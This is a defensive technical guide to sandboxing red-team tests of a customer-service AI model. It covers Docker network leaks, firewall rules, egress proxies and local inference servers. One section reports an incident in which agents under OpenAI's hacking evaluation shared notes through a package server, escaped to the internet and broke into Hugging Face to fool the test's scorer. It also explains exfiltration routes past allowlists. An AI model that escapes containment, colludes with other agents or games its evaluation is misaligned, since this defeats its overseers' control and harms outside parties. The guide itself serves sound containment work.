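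On user-defined networks, containers send DNS queries to Docker's built-in server at 127.0.0.11. It resolves the names of other containers on the network and forwards queries for outside names to the DNS servers the host uses.

OSV's *GHSA-mq39-4gv4-mvpx* (2024) explains how Docker's handling of DNS queries created a leak from internal networks, listed as CVE-2024-29018. Docker was designed to forward each query through the container's own network connection, so queries from an internal network couldn't get out. But many Linux systems run a local DNS service on a loopback address of the host, which a container can't reach. To make lookups work on those systems, Docker sent the queries from the host instead, which bypassed the internal network's restrictions.

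Docker fixed the flaw in versions 23.0.11, 25.0.5 and 26.0.0-rc3, so the current version, 29.10.1, no longer forwards outside lookups from internal networks. Docker Desktop never had the flaw. The advisory rates it medium severity, 5.9 out of 10. It was more serious than that for a lab trying to keep data inside a sandbox, because Docker's documentation had promised complete isolation from outside communication.

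The fix doesn't change ordinary bridges, where forwarding outside lookups is the intended behaviour. If the workstation uses a local DNS service, the questions from `lab-net` may leave from the host's side, and none of the rules for `lab0` will see them. The testers can prevent this with two more lines for the sandbox in `compose.yaml`:

```yaml
    dns: ["127.0.0.1"]
    extra_hosts: ["courier.test:192.168.1.50"]
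```

When a DNS server is set explicitly, Docker sends queries to it from the container's own network. Here the server is set to 127.0.0.1, which is the container itself. The container runs no DNS server, so outside lookups fail. The second line lets the sandbox resolve the one hostname it needs. Code could still query a public DNS server directly, but that packet would have to cross `lab0`, where the firewall drops it.

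### IPv6 without matching rules

`iptables` filters only IPv4 traffic, so a sandbox with an IPv6 address could still connect to the internet even if every rule worked as intended.

Docker doesn't normally give a new bridge IPv6 addresses unless somebody asks for them with `--ipv6`, and the testers' network doesn't need them. They should still add the drop rules with `ip6tables`, in case one of them later changes the network:

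```bash
sudo ip6tables -I DOCKER-USER -i lab0 -j DROP
sudo ip6tables -I DOCKER-USER -o lab0 -j DROP
sudo ip6tables -I INPUT -i lab0 -j DROP
```

Tenable's *CVE-2024-32473* describes a Docker flaw that left IPv6 on in containers attached to `macvlan` and `ipvlan` networks set up for IPv4 only. These containers might communicate with other machines on the local network. Docker fixed this in version 26.0.2. The advisory also gives a setting that turns IPv6 off inside any container, `--sysctl=net.ipv6.conf.all.disable_ipv6=1`.

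### The local network and cloud metadata

The four rules for the laptop already block the rest of the local network, including the router's settings page, printers and network drives. Some tests need a wider connection, and then the testers have to block private addresses explicitly. For a bridge that may use the public internet but nothing nearby, they would replace the rule for the laptop and the third rule, which drops everything from the sandbox, with drop rules for these destinations:

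| Destination | What is usually there |
|---|---|
| 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16 | Home and office networks, other containers |
| 100.64.0.0/10 | Some VPNs and internet providers' internal networks |
| 169.254.0.0/16 | Cloud metadata services and other link-local addresses |

The sandbox can still reach the internet when a rule blocks 172.16.0.0/12, even though the sandbox's gateway is in that range. The rule checks only a packet's destination, and a packet sent to a website through the gateway has the website's address as its destination.

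When a lab runs on a cloud machine rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, a metadata service at 169.254.169.254 provides the machine's configuration. It may also provide temporary credentials for the owner's cloud account. If a container can connect to the service, code in the sandbox may be able to obtain those credentials, even though nobody put a key in the container. Amazon also offers the service over IPv6, at fd00:ec2::254.

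Testers should block the metadata service themselves, even if a container currently can't connect to it. Docker 29.5.3, released in June 2026, repaired access to Amazon's metadata service for rootless containers using the new default driver. Anyone who had relied on that fault for isolation lost that protection in a routine update. A cloud machine for red teaming should also have no permissions attached to it, so that the service has no useful credentials to return.

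Blocking a list of addresses protects other machines on the local network, but agents can still reach the rest of the internet, where UK AISI's agents took their unsanctioned actions.

### Docker's nftables backend

iptables is gradually giving way to nftables, a newer way of managing the kernel's packet filter. On most Linux systems the `iptables` command already translates its rules into nftables behind the scenes. In version 29.0.0, released in November 2025, Docker added the option of creating nftables rules directly. Docker (2025) announced that this backend would become the default in a future release, and that support for iptables would be deprecated.

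A year later, iptables is still the default and Docker still labels nftables experimental. Since version 29.10.0, released on 16 November 2026, machines that use the nftables backend can join a Swarm, Docker's system for running containers across several machines. The `docker info` command shows which backend is in use.

Docker's nftables backend has no DOCKER-USER chain, but after a switch from iptables, existing rules in that chain keep working until the next reboot. Docker explains that restarting with nftables doesn't remove the jump from FORWARD to DOCKER-USER. The reboot removes it and Docker doesn't create it again, so any rules in DOCKER-USER then have no effect.

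A careful tester could therefore switch backends, confirm that the sandbox is still blocked, and find a week later that it has had open internet access since the last reboot. The test results might not reveal the change. A start-up script that adds rules to DOCKER-USER might print an error because the chain no longer exists, but few people read such messages. If the script creates the chain when it is missing, it won't print an error.

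With nftables, the testers put their rules in a table of their own. This one replaces all the `iptables` and `ip6tables` commands for `lab0`:

```text
table inet lab_egress
delete table inet lab_egress

table inet lab_egress {
  chain forward {
    type filter hook forward priority filter - 1; policy accept;
    oifname "lab0" ct state established,related accept
    iifname "lab0" ip daddr 192.168.1.50 tcp dport 8080 accept
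    iifname "lab0" counter drop
    oifname "lab0" counter drop
  }
  chain input {
    type filter hook input priority filter - 1; policy accept;
    iifname { "lab0", "virbr-lab" } ct state established,related accept
    iifname { "lab0", "virbr-lab" } counter drop
  }
}
```

The first two lines delete any earlier copy of the table, so loading the file twice doesn't duplicate the rules. `inet` makes the table apply to both IPv4 and IPv6. The kernel checks the rules in the order they appear, so they don't have to be entered in reverse. `counter` counts the packets that each drop rule matches.

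Dropping a packet is final, but accepting one has a weaker effect in nftables than in DOCKER-USER. It ends the checks in that nftables chain, but Docker's rules can still drop the packet. This is fine for the laptop, because Docker allows outgoing connections anyway. To override one of Docker's drop rules, a tester must put a numerical mark on the packet and set Docker's `--bridge-accept-fwmark` option to accept that mark.

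The same table works while Docker is using iptables, because the kernel applies both sets of rules and either set can drop a packet. The testers can use this table from the start and leave DOCKER-USER empty, and their block will keep working if Docker's firewall backend later changes.

With iptables, Docker turns on IP forwarding, the kernel setting that lets a machine pass packets between networks, and sets the kernel to drop forwarded packets that no rule accepts. With nftables, it does neither, and it reports an error if it needs forwarding and the setting is off. Turning forwarding on by hand may also let the workstation pass traffic between its other networks, for example from Wi-Fi to a wired office network. Docker recommends adding rules that block this.

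### Keeping the rules after a restart

Firewall rules entered by hand exist only in the kernel's memory, so rules in DOCKER-USER survive a restart of Docker but not a reboot of the workstation. Reloading firewalld, which is common on Fedora and Red Hat Linux, may also clear them. Docker then restores its own rules and the DOCKER-USER chain, but not the rules the testers added to that chain, because it has no saved copy of them. Version 29.10.0 fixed two cases in which Docker failed to restore its own rules after firewalld was stopped or started.

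The usual tool for saving iptables rules, `iptables-persistent`, stores everything it finds, including Docker's temporary rules for containers that may no longer exist. A separate file with only the testers' table is cleaner. They can save it as `/etc/lab-egress.nft` and load it with a small systemd service, systemd being the program that starts services on most Linux systems:

```ini
[Unit]
Description=Firewall rules for the red-teaming lab
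After=nftables.service
Before=docker.service

[Service]
Type=oneshot
RemainAfterExit=yes
ExecStart=/usr/sbin/nft -f /etc/lab-egress.nft

[Install]
RequiredBy=docker.service
```

They save this as `/etc/systemd/system/lab-egress.service` and run `sudo systemctl enable lab-egress`. The `Before` line loads the rules before Docker starts, so a container that restarts automatically never has a few seconds of open access. With `RequiredBy`, a mistake in the rules file stops Docker from starting. This is annoying, but somebody will notice it, while Docker running without the firewall would show no visible problem.

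Debian's standard nftables file, `/etc/nftables.conf`, is a bad place for the lab's table because it begins with a command that deletes every existing rule. This does no harm during start-up, but if a tester edits the file and reloads it while Docker is running, the command deletes Docker's rules and the lab's table. After that, the testers should restart Docker, load their own file again and check the block from inside a sandbox.

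## Allowing only selected connections: package mirrors and proxies

The refund assistant works from a file of invented orders, so it hasn't needed a network. Suppose the shop now wants it to read customers' PDF receipts and plans to let it install whatever Python packages it needs. The sandbox then needs a source of packages, but the firewall rules for the laptop don't suit public websites.

### Five ways to supply packages and files

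The testers have five options, listed here from the least exposed to the most:

| Option | What the sandbox can connect to | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Build everything into the image | Nothing | Packages and datasets known in advance |
| Copy files in by hand | Nothing | Files that differ from test to test |
| Read-only local mirror | One server with no internet connection | Agents that choose their own packages |
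| Filtering proxy | Named websites | A live outside service, or packages nobody can predict |
| Open internet | Everything | Rare cases, with somebody watching |

The safest downloads happen before the test starts. OpenAI runs the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent, this way. Set-up scripts can use the internet to install packages, and by default the agent then works offline. The two testers can do the same with one command:

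```bash
docker run --rm -v "$PWD/wheels:/wheels" python:3.13-slim \
  pip download --only-binary=:all: -d /wheels pypdf pandas
```

This saves two packages and their dependencies in a folder called `wheels`. The `--only-binary` option makes pip, Python's package installer, skip source packages, which can run their own code while pip prepares them. The testers copy the folder into the sandbox image, which should use the Python version the packages were downloaded for, and set `PIP_NO_INDEX=1` and `PIP_FIND_LINKS=/wheels` there. When the assistant runs `pip install pypdf`, pip can then install the package from the folder even though the container has no network.

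Copying by hand suits files such as a receipt containing a hidden instruction. Inspect can copy a specified set of files into the sandbox at the start of each test. Somebody should read the files first, because a real receipt may include a customer's name.

If several machines need the same packages, a small web server on the internal network can supply them. It should accept no uploads and have no internet connection. Many package servers instead fetch a package from the public site when somebody first requests it, then keep a copy. Because requests from the sandbox can make such a server connect to the internet, it is a proxy for security purposes.

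With a fixed collection of packages, the assistant will sometimes try to install one that isn't there. Inspect's log contains the install command, so the testers can add the package and repeat the test. They need a filtering proxy only if they keep having to add packages or the test depends on a live service.

### How a filtering proxy decides

A sandbox behind a filtering proxy has no direct route to the internet. Programs send their requests to the proxy, whose address they usually read from the `HTTPS_PROXY` environment variable. The proxy makes the connection if the request passes its checks.

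The proxy first compares the requested host name with its allowlist. Exact names are safest, because a wildcard such as `*.example.com` also admits every subdomain, including any that strangers can create. The default for names that match no rule matters even more. Docker's *Network policies*, written for an experimental version of Docker Sandboxes, uses "allowlist mode" for a policy that permits everything except the listed destinations, and "denylist mode" for the reverse. A tester who chose "allowlist mode" because of its name would have allowed connections to every unlisted destination.

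The proxy should then look up the name and check the resulting address. Otherwise, whoever controls an allowed site's DNS record could point it at the testers' router or a cloud metadata service. Docker's proxy skipped this check for hosts that the user had explicitly allowed. Anthropic's proxy for shell commands run by its coding agent, Claude Code, refuses names that resolve only to the machine itself or to link-local addresses such as the metadata service's. But it lets an allowed name resolve to a private address such as 10.0.0.5, so the testers need a stricter rule than either proxy's.

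HTTPS encrypts the page address and content of a request, but the server's name usually stays readable because the program sends it at the start of the connection. A proxy can therefore check the name without decrypting anything. Squid's *SslBump Peek and Splice* describes how Squid, a free proxy program, "peeks" at the name and then "splices" the connection, passing the encrypted data along unread. Jeffries (2019), in *Peek and splice where SNI not present*, advised a user with similar rules to run the latest version of Squid to keep its handling of encryption up to date.

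A program can get around a domain name check by naming an allowed site when it opens a connection, then requesting a blocked one inside the encrypted traffic. If the same content delivery network serves both sites, the request may reach the blocked one. This is called domain fronting, and Docker and Anthropic warn that it may bypass their filters.

A proxy has to decrypt a request to see all of it. It presents the sandbox with its own certificate instead of the website's, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. The sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificates, and programs that accept only the website's own certificate stop working. Decryption also lets the proxy read every password that passes through, so a break-in there does more damage. Docker's proxy decrypts by default and can exempt chosen hosts, while Claude Code's leaves traffic encrypted unless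 the user turns on an experimental setting.

A proxy that decrypts traffic can filter requests by HTTP method, which specifies the type of action requested. GET retrieves a page, and POST usually submits data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option that limits Codex to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, three methods meant for reading. The proxy can also log each page an agent requested. Without decryption, its log contains little more than host names, times and amounts of data.

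### Hawk's egress proxy

METR combines these checks in Hawk. For a test at the "strict" level that names some websites, Hawk normally starts a separate proxy outside the sandbox. If the refund assistant ran in Hawk with `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org` on its list, a request from pip would go through these steps:

1. The proxy decrypts the request and tidies the page address, for example by resolving `..` segments. It removes headers that some websites would treat as the real method or host.
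2. It compares the request with the rules in order, and the first match decides. A host that is simply on the list accepts only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, with at most one byte of content.
3. It looks up the host's address and refuses private, link-local, loopback and reserved ranges.
4. It checks the website's certificate and opens its own connection, to port 443 or 80 only.
5. It records the method, host, page address, result and matching rule.

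Researchers can write extra rules that name a host and its permitted methods and paths. A built-in exception for GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket lets an agent download a code repository with `git clone` but not upload changes with `git push`.

Listing the exact hostnames to allow takes some work. A download from Hugging Face, for instance, needs two hosts besides `hf.co`. Programs that ignore the proxy variables, such as ssh and some Java software, can't connect to named hosts. Some versions of the download tool wget fail on every HTTPS address.

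METR states that data can still leave through an allowed host. The limit on methods doesn't restrict what an agent puts in a page address, a query or a header, or what the website does when it receives a GET request. For example, the assistant could request a page on `pypi.org` whose address contains "jane-smith-12-high-street". Even if the page doesn't exist, the request would send the customer's name to PyPI's servers. This leak matters little if only PyPI's staff can read the logs, but a great deal if the allowed site publishes what visitors send or fetches other pages on request.

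Even when Hawk's proxy supplies the credential, an agent can still send a different key in the query or another header, so an agent that finds somebody else's key could use it on an allowed site. The proxy's log may also be incomplete, since METR describes it as best effort. When choosing sites for an allowlist, testers should consider who could read anything the agent sent there. GitHub is a poor choice by this measure because anyone can publish on it.

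### A proxy for the refund assistant

If the testers can't predict which packages a hosted model will want, they can build a simpler proxy with Squid. The sandbox sits on an internal network, and the proxy joins both that network and an ordinary bridge:

```bash
docker network create \
  -o com.docker.network.bridge.name=lab1 \
  -o com.docker.network.bridge.enable_icc=false \
  lab-out
```

In `compose.yaml`, they keep the sandbox's hardened settings but replace its `network_mode` and `tmpfs` lines:

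```yaml
services:
  default:
    # other hardened settings as before
    networks: [inside]
    tmpfs: ["/tmp:size=256m,exec"]
    environment:
      HTTPS_PROXY: http://proxy:3128
      PIP_TARGET: /tmp/packages
      PYTHONPATH: /tmp/packages
  proxy:
    build: ./proxy
    networks: [inside, outside]
    sysctls:
      net.ipv4.ip_forward: 0
    security_opt: ["no-new-privileges=true"]
    logging:
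      driver: journald
networks:
  inside:
    internal: true
    driver_opts:
      com.docker.network.bridge.gateway_mode_ipv4: isolated
  outside:
    name: lab-out
    external: true
```

The image's files are read-only, so pip installs into the temporary folder. `exec` allows compiled libraries to load from there. Turning off `ip_forward` stops the proxy container from passing packets between its two networks, so traffic can cross only through Squid. The `journald` line sends the container's output to the system journal, which remains after Inspect deletes the container.

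The `proxy` folder contains a two-line Dockerfile, which starts from the `ubuntu/squid` image and copies in this `squid.conf`:

```text
http_port 3128
acl packages dstdomain -n pypi.org files.pythonhosted.org
acl tls port 443
acl local dst 0.0.0.0/8 10.0.0.0/8 100.64.0.0/10 127.0.0.0/8
acl local dst 169.254.0.0/16 172.16.0.0/12 192.168.0.0/16
acl local dst ::1 fc00::/7 fe80::/10

http_access deny !packages
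http_access deny !CONNECT
http_access deny !tls
http_access deny local
http_access allow all
cache deny all
```

Squid applies the `http_access` lines from top to bottom. It refuses every host except the two package sites, then anything other than an encrypted connection to port 443, and then any name that resolves to a local address. The name check has to come first because the `local` rule requires Squid to look up the host's address. If Squid did that for every request, code in the sandbox could leak data through lookups of invented names. When a request gives only an IP address, the `-n` option stops Squid from looking up the matching name in DNS. Without it, the address's owner could make that lookup return `pypi.org`.

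This configuration doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't restrict HTTP methods or detect domain fronting. Squid logs the host and the amount of data, and Inspect's record of the assistant's commands includes the package names. After 20 or 30 conversations, the testers will know which packages the assistant tends to install. They can then put those in the `wheels` folder and turn the network off again.

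When the sandbox runs inside an isolated virtual machine, a proxy container in the same VM has no internet connection either. Squid should then run in a second small VM, with one network card on the isolated network and another on libvirt's default network. Code that took over the first VM would still have to get past the second.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's sandboxes also depended on a package server, and in July 2026 agents used it to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face. The agents had no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement on the incident that they could only install packages, through an internal server that acted as a proxy and cache for public package sites. The server was Artifactory, made by the software company JFrog. According to OpenAI's technical report, many separate runs used the same Artifactory credentials.

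The first warnings came from training runs. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it, which the shared credentials allowed it to do. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to connect to the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around then, but the leaders who handled the later security incident didn't know how significant it was.

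On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the server. An alert the next day led responders to the hacking evaluation behind the activity, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Artifactory failed under the load on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the routes it knew were vulnerable and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were online again through the rebuilt server. They then exploited another previously unknown flaw and found a new way to leave each other notes.

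The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They estimate that about 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it.

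Between 10 and 13 July, agents used credentials they had found on the public internet and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets. They also copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity linked to Artifactory's accounts, and staff connected it to the break-in the next day.

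OpenAI then removed Artifactory from the research system involved. It required a microVM for every workload there and at first blocked all outbound traffic from those workloads. OpenAI has since added controls meant to stop a break-in at one supporting service from opening a route to the internet by itself. High-risk tests may now use only cached internet access, and only when a task needs it.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that speed of repair now matters most in security. JFrog, which released fixes in July, has an obvious interest in this view. The incident only partly supports it, because OpenAI's rebuilt server kept agents off the internet for about two days before they found another way through. JFrog's other lesson, that an upload credential left in place can become a shared memory for agents, is more useful to a lab. A lab still needs to update its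 server promptly. In September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) listed further Artifactory flaws that attackers were exploiting, so a server updated in July needed updating again.

### Rules for anything that tests share

Two people can apply these lessons more easily than a large company can, because they have only one small proxy to look after.

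- **Use separate credentials for each run, or none.** PyPI doesn't require any. For a private service, the testers should create a key that can only read, and cancel it after the run.
- **Don't let separate runs write to the same place.** In the layout above, each test has its own proxy, which keeps no cache and disappears afterwards. Read-only access isn't always enough. Wijk and colleagues found that agents noticed one another partly because the package cache showed which files others had fetched.
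- **Treat the proxy as part of the sandbox's boundary.** Code in the sandbox can send it anything, so it needs the same regular updates as Docker. It should hold no API key and have no access to the testers' folders.
- **Put an independent control behind it.** Firewall rules for `lab1` should limit the proxy to port 443 on public addresses and to one DNS server.

If code took over Squid, those firewall rules would still protect the testers' home network. But the code could connect to almost any public website, because the firewall can't check domain names. Using the `wheels` folder avoids that risk, since a sandbox without a network has no proxy to attack.

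### Web search and code tools at the provider

When a hosted model uses its provider's web search, the provider's computers contact the websites, so the lab's firewall and proxy have no effect on those requests. The only traffic at the workstation is the encrypted connection between the runner and the provider's API, which the testers have to allow anyway.

If they turn on web search for the hosted version of the refund assistant, they create two risks, even if the sandbox has no network access. A hostile prompt could make the assistant search for a customer's name and address, which would send those details out in the query. A search result could also contain a hidden instruction, which would then enter the conversation.

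For strict runs, METR can configure Middleman, the gateway that carries Hawk's model requests, to refuse requests that use a provider's web search or page fetching, or that give the provider's code-execution container a network connection. It also refuses requests that identify an image or file by its web address, since the provider's servers would have to fetch it. These refusals apply regardless of which sites the sandbox's own list allows. The error message doesn't mention the setting that would lift the restriction, because the model under test might read it.

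Coding agents can have a similar gap on the tester's own machine. In Claude Code, the sandbox's list of allowed domains applies to shell commands but not to the WebFetch and WebSearch tools, which have separate permission rules. Testers can close the gap by running the whole program inside a container or VM.

For the refund assistant, the testers should leave the provider's tools off and send images in the request rather than as links. They should also read the first logged request in full, in case a default setting has added a tool they didn't ask for. If the shop's live assistant will have web search, some tests must include it, and those tests should use only invented customers.

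## Running a model locally with Ollama, llama.cpp or vLLM

In the testers' layout, the local model runs on the workstation, outside the sandbox, and the runner reaches it through an inference server. The choice of server can change the results. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models on five servers and a reference program, with the same prompts and graphics card. The success rate of a standard set of jailbreaks against DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B varied by 8.9 percentage points across the six programs. Llama 3.1 8B was robust on all six.

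### From request to reply

When Inspect sends a test prompt, such as the one about order 1042, the server works through these steps:

1. It combines the standing instructions, the customer's message and the tool description into one long text, because the model has no separate input for tools. To do this it uses the model's chat template, a pattern that puts special markers around each speaker's words.
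2. It splits the text into tokens and runs them through the model, many at a time. Each layer of the model computes two sets of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and the server stores them in the key-value cache.
3. The model scores every possible next token. The server turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token according to its sampling settings, such as temperature.
4. The server adds that token to the text and repeats step 3. Each new token depends on the keys and values of all the earlier ones, and the cache saves the server from computing them again.
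5. Generation stops when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The server separates out any tool request or reasoning and returns the reply, usually with token counts and the reason it stopped.

If the next request begins with the same text, the server can reuse that part of the cache. This is called prefix caching, and it saves time in red teaming because every test of the assistant starts with the same instructions.

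### Comparing the three servers

Ollama is the easiest to set up because one command downloads a model and starts it with most settings already chosen. llama.cpp's server, `llama-server`, loads a GGUF file and lets you configure almost everything. vLLM is designed to serve many users at once and usually loads a model folder in Hugging Face format.

| | Ollama | llama.cpp's server | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
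| Set-up | Installer, then a model name | One program and one model file | Python package or container |
| Usual 4-bit formats | GGUF | GGUF | AWQ, GPTQ |
| Hardware | Graphics card, processor or both | Graphics card, processor or both | Mainly graphics cards |
| Parallel requests | One at a time by default | Several by default | Many by default |
| Control over settings | Model recipe and environment variables | Command-line options | Command-line options and the model's own files |

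Pape and colleagues also measured speed on an H100, an expensive data-centre card, with 16-bit models and one request at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM produced 107 tokens a second, llama.cpp 102 and Ollama 100. The gap was wider for Qwen3 30B, with vLLM at 127, llama.cpp at 94 and Ollama at 101. Ollama took about 0.11 seconds to start replying with the Llama model, and the other two took less than 0.03. These differences matter little in an overnight run.

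The figures don't compare how the servers handle many requests at once, and handling them well is the main reason to choose vLLM. Pape and colleagues left llama.cpp and Ollama out of their test of batching (processing several requests together) because they considered neither to support it natively. However, they ran llama.cpp through a Python package, and Debian's *llama-server*, the manual page for llama.cpp's own server, lists batching as on by default. Ollama's *FAQ* describes a setting, `OLLAMA_NUM_PARALLEL`, that raises its limit on simultaneous requests above one.

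llama.cpp suits the two testers best. They can choose the exact file, and it runs Q4_K_M, the 4-bit format that changed refusals least in the earlier comparisons. On a 24 GB card, vLLM would probably mean AWQ or GPTQ, the formats that lost refusals in most of the copies Kadadekar tested. Ollama is fine for a first look at several models. If the shop will run the assistant on vLLM, though, the final tests should use vLLM too, with the same model files.

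### What fits on a 24 GB card

The card has to hold the model's parameters and the cache. Two formulas give their sizes in bytes:

```text
parameters = number of parameters x bits per parameter / 8

cache = 2 x layers x key-value heads x head size
        x bytes per value x tokens x parallel requests
```

The 2 counts the key and the value that the server stores for each token. Each layer has several key-value heads, which store separate keys and values, and the head size is how many numbers are in each key or value.

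Suppose the testers choose a model with 32 billion parameters in Q4_K_M format. This format averages about 4.85 bits per parameter, rather than the 4 its name suggests, because it also stores scaling factors and keeps some parameters at higher precision. The parameters therefore take up 32 billion × 4.85 / 8 = 19.4 GB.

If the model has 64 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and each value takes 2 bytes, one token needs 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB. A conversation of 8,192 tokens needs 2 GiB. Docker's *Configuration options* gives a rough guide of 100 to 500 MB per 1,000 tokens, and this model uses about 262 MB.

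Graphics card makers generally mean 24 GiB when they write 24 GB, and a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB. In GiB, the budget looks like this:

| | One conversation | Two conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Cache | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Left over | 3.9 | 1.9 |

The leftover memory has to hold the server's working buffers, the graphics driver's data and the workstation's desktop. llama.cpp also tries to keep 1 GiB free. Only one conversation fits safely.

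A model with 27 billion parameters is more practical and takes 15.2 GiB in the same format. If its layers and heads match the example, one conversation of 16,384 tokens brings the total to 19.2 GiB. The longer conversation is more useful to the testers than a second parallel one, because the assistant's Python code can print a lot of text.

Testers should replace the example's values with those of their own model, which its developer normally publishes in `config.json`, usually under the names `num_hidden_layers`, `num_key_value_heads` and `head_dim`. Some newer models keep a full cache in only some of their layers, so the formula overestimates the memory they need unless testers count only those layers.

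Other models are built from many "experts" and use only a few for each token. The example server in mvysny's *A tour of llama.cpp's llama-server HTTP endpoints* runs one of these, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The name means that it has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. All 35 billion count towards memory, so at 4.85 bits per parameter they take 19.8 GiB. llama.cpp can keep some of the experts in the computer's ordinary memory, which frees space on the card but slows the model down.

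The server can also quantize the cache. According to Ollama's *FAQ*, an 8-bit cache takes about half the memory of the default and usually has no noticeable effect on quality. This describes ordinary use, and testers shouldn't assume it holds for refusals. If they need to save memory, they should use the same cache format in every run they compare.

Memory also limits speed. The card has to read nearly all of a conventional model's parameters to produce each token. If it reads 1,000 GB a second and the 27-billion-parameter model takes 16.4 GB, it can't produce more than about 61 tokens a second for one conversation. At 500 tokens each, the testers' 1,000 local conversations would take over two hours if run one at a time, and considerably longer if the model writes out its reasoning. Batching helps because the card can read the parameters once for several conversations.

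The card probably can't hold both the target and a local judge model. If they don't fit together, Ollama waits until the loaded model is idle, then swaps in the other. If the runner scores each reply as it arrives, it could reload many gigabytes for every test. Inspect can instead save all the replies unscored and score the logs later, so the testers load each model once.

### When the context is too short

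The context length is the maximum number of tokens in a conversation, including the reply. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of mistakes in language model security research, lists cutting off text that exceeds this limit as a common pitfall.

Customer-service prompts can be long. Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, tested agents for a simulated bank with 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens in all. An average task required 18.6 of these documents, and in one version of the test the agent received them in its standing instructions. At average length they would take about 5,200 tokens, too many for a 4,096-token context. If a server cut off part of the shop's prompt, the results could mislead the two testers. The assistant would look easy to attack if it never received the rule against sharing names. It could also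 look safer than it is, because it couldn't leak the order file if the description of the Python tool was missing.

Ollama's documentation is inconsistent about the default context length. The *FAQ* gives 4,096 tokens, while *Context length* gives about 4,000 for cards with less than 24 GiB of memory, 32,000 from 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 above that. The testers' 24 GB card may report slightly less than 24 GiB, so it could get either of the first two defaults. The smaller one could lose instructions. With the 32-billion-parameter example, a 32,000-token cache would take about 8 GiB, which doesn't fit on the card alongside the model. Ollama might then move part of the model to the processor, which is much slower. The command `ollama ps` shows the actual context length and how much of the model is on the card.

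OpenAI's request format, which most attack tools use, has no field for context length, so the testers have to set it on the server. Stanford Sherlock, the documentation of a university computing cluster, recommends a Modelfile, Ollama's recipe for a customised model:

```text
FROM support-model
PARAMETER num_ctx 16384
PARAMETER repeat_penalty 1.0
```

Running `ollama create support-local -f Modelfile` saves these settings under a new name.

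llama.cpp normally takes the context length from the model, but by default it also adjusts any setting the user has left open so that the model fits in memory. This can reduce the context to 4,096 tokens. Setting it explicitly with `-c` prevents that. The two programs also count differently when they handle requests in parallel. Ollama gives each request the full context length and multiplies the memory, while llama.cpp treats the number after `-c` as a total for all of them.

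A successful attack is more likely than an ordinary conversation to overflow the context. If a hostile prompt makes the assistant print the whole order file, the output adds thousands of tokens to the conversation. The model may then lose its instructions, or the server may return an error before the assistant can reply. Testers should therefore check the code's output as well as the final message for leaked names, and record context errors as a separate result.

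Testers can check whether the server is discarding text by putting an invented code word in the first line of the system prompt and asking the model to repeat it at the end of a long test conversation. They should also watch the prompt token count that the server returns. If the count stops rising while the conversation keeps growing, the server is discarding text.

### Chat templates and refused tools

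A chat template labels the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies with markers the model learned in training. With another model's template, the model may treat the system prompt as part of the user's message, or fail to end its reply where it should. The effect on attacks is hard to predict. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), using the chat template lowered the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and raised it against Qwen3 4B.

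llama.cpp uses the template stored in the model file unless the user chooses another. vLLM takes it from the model's files or a start-up option, and Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* shows that by default it ignores any template sent with a request. Even the right template doesn't guarantee the right text. Pape and colleagues applied each model's template themselves and asked Ollama 0.13.5 to leave the result alone, but it still added a marker for the start of the text. Removing that marker raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a mathematics test by 8.3 points.

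To see what the model receives, the testers can start llama.cpp once with `--log-prompts-dir`, which saves prompts to a folder. They should read one in full to check that the rules, the tool description and the customer's message are all in the right places.

Tool requests can fail before they reach the model. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent the same kind of request to several servers. Ollama 0.30.8 rejected it for Phi-3 and Gemma 3 because their templates weren't marked as supporting tools. After retrying without success, the testing program saved a general error message as the model's reply. Counting tool calls in that log would have given both models a score of 0%, although neither had run. llama.cpp accepted the same request for the same model files and returned a text reply.

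vLLM rejected the request for a different reason. It needs two start-up options, `--enable-auto-tool-choice` and `--tool-call-parser`, before it accepts tool requests in this form. Even with them, a small Qwen model wrote its tool call in a format that the chosen parser didn't recognise. In the refund test, either fault would mean that no Python ever ran, and the logs would show an assistant that never leaked the order file.

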